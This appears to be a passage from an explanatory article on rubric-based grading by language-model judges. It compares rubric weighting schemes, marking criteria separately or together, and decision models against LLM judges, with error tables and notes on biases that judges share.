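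The weights may matter more when the scores are used to train a model, because training can magnify small marking errors. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each version of the rubrics and tested it on BiGGen Bench, a set of varied open-ended tasks. The model scored 82.8% with correlation-aware weights, 81.3% with equal weights and 80.6% with weights chosen by a model. Correlation-aware weights are less useful if the rubric writer has already removed most of the overlap between criteria.

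### Marking criteria one at a time or all together

A judge can mark each criterion in a separate call or mark the whole rubric at once. The main argument for separate calls is that they reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. But the judge then has to reread the response for every criterion.

RAND's list-of-items method tests this question directly, because the experts' items stay the same and only the number of calls changes. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the marking scale.

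| Judge | Biology, together | Biology, one at a time | DNA orders, together | DNA orders, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

On the biology questions, which had 1 to 22 items each, marking one item at a time helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle several criteria at once. On the DNA orders, all five models did worse when marking one item at a time. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, and the largest is Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement on biology.

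Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared newer language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with decision models on 5,003 criterion marks from seven benchmarks. Decision models read the whole rubric at once and return a probability for each permitted mark, without written reasoning. Each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, whether the language models marked criteria separately or together. The language models cost at least 16 times as much. Marking criteria separately therefore did not give them a general advantage over a much cheaper system that marks all criteria together.

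Neither way of marking removes errors that judges share. On rating scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human marks. When Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors each decision model was most confident about, more than 85% of the language models' marks repeated them. On a set of learners' essays, the three main language models, marking one criterion at a time, matched the human mark only 14% to 30% of the time, while human raters matched one another 51% of the time. The models marked too low on average, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the rubric didn't state. Splitting a rubric can't correct this kind of bias, because if a judge marks each of ten criteria half a level too low, the average will also be half a level too low.
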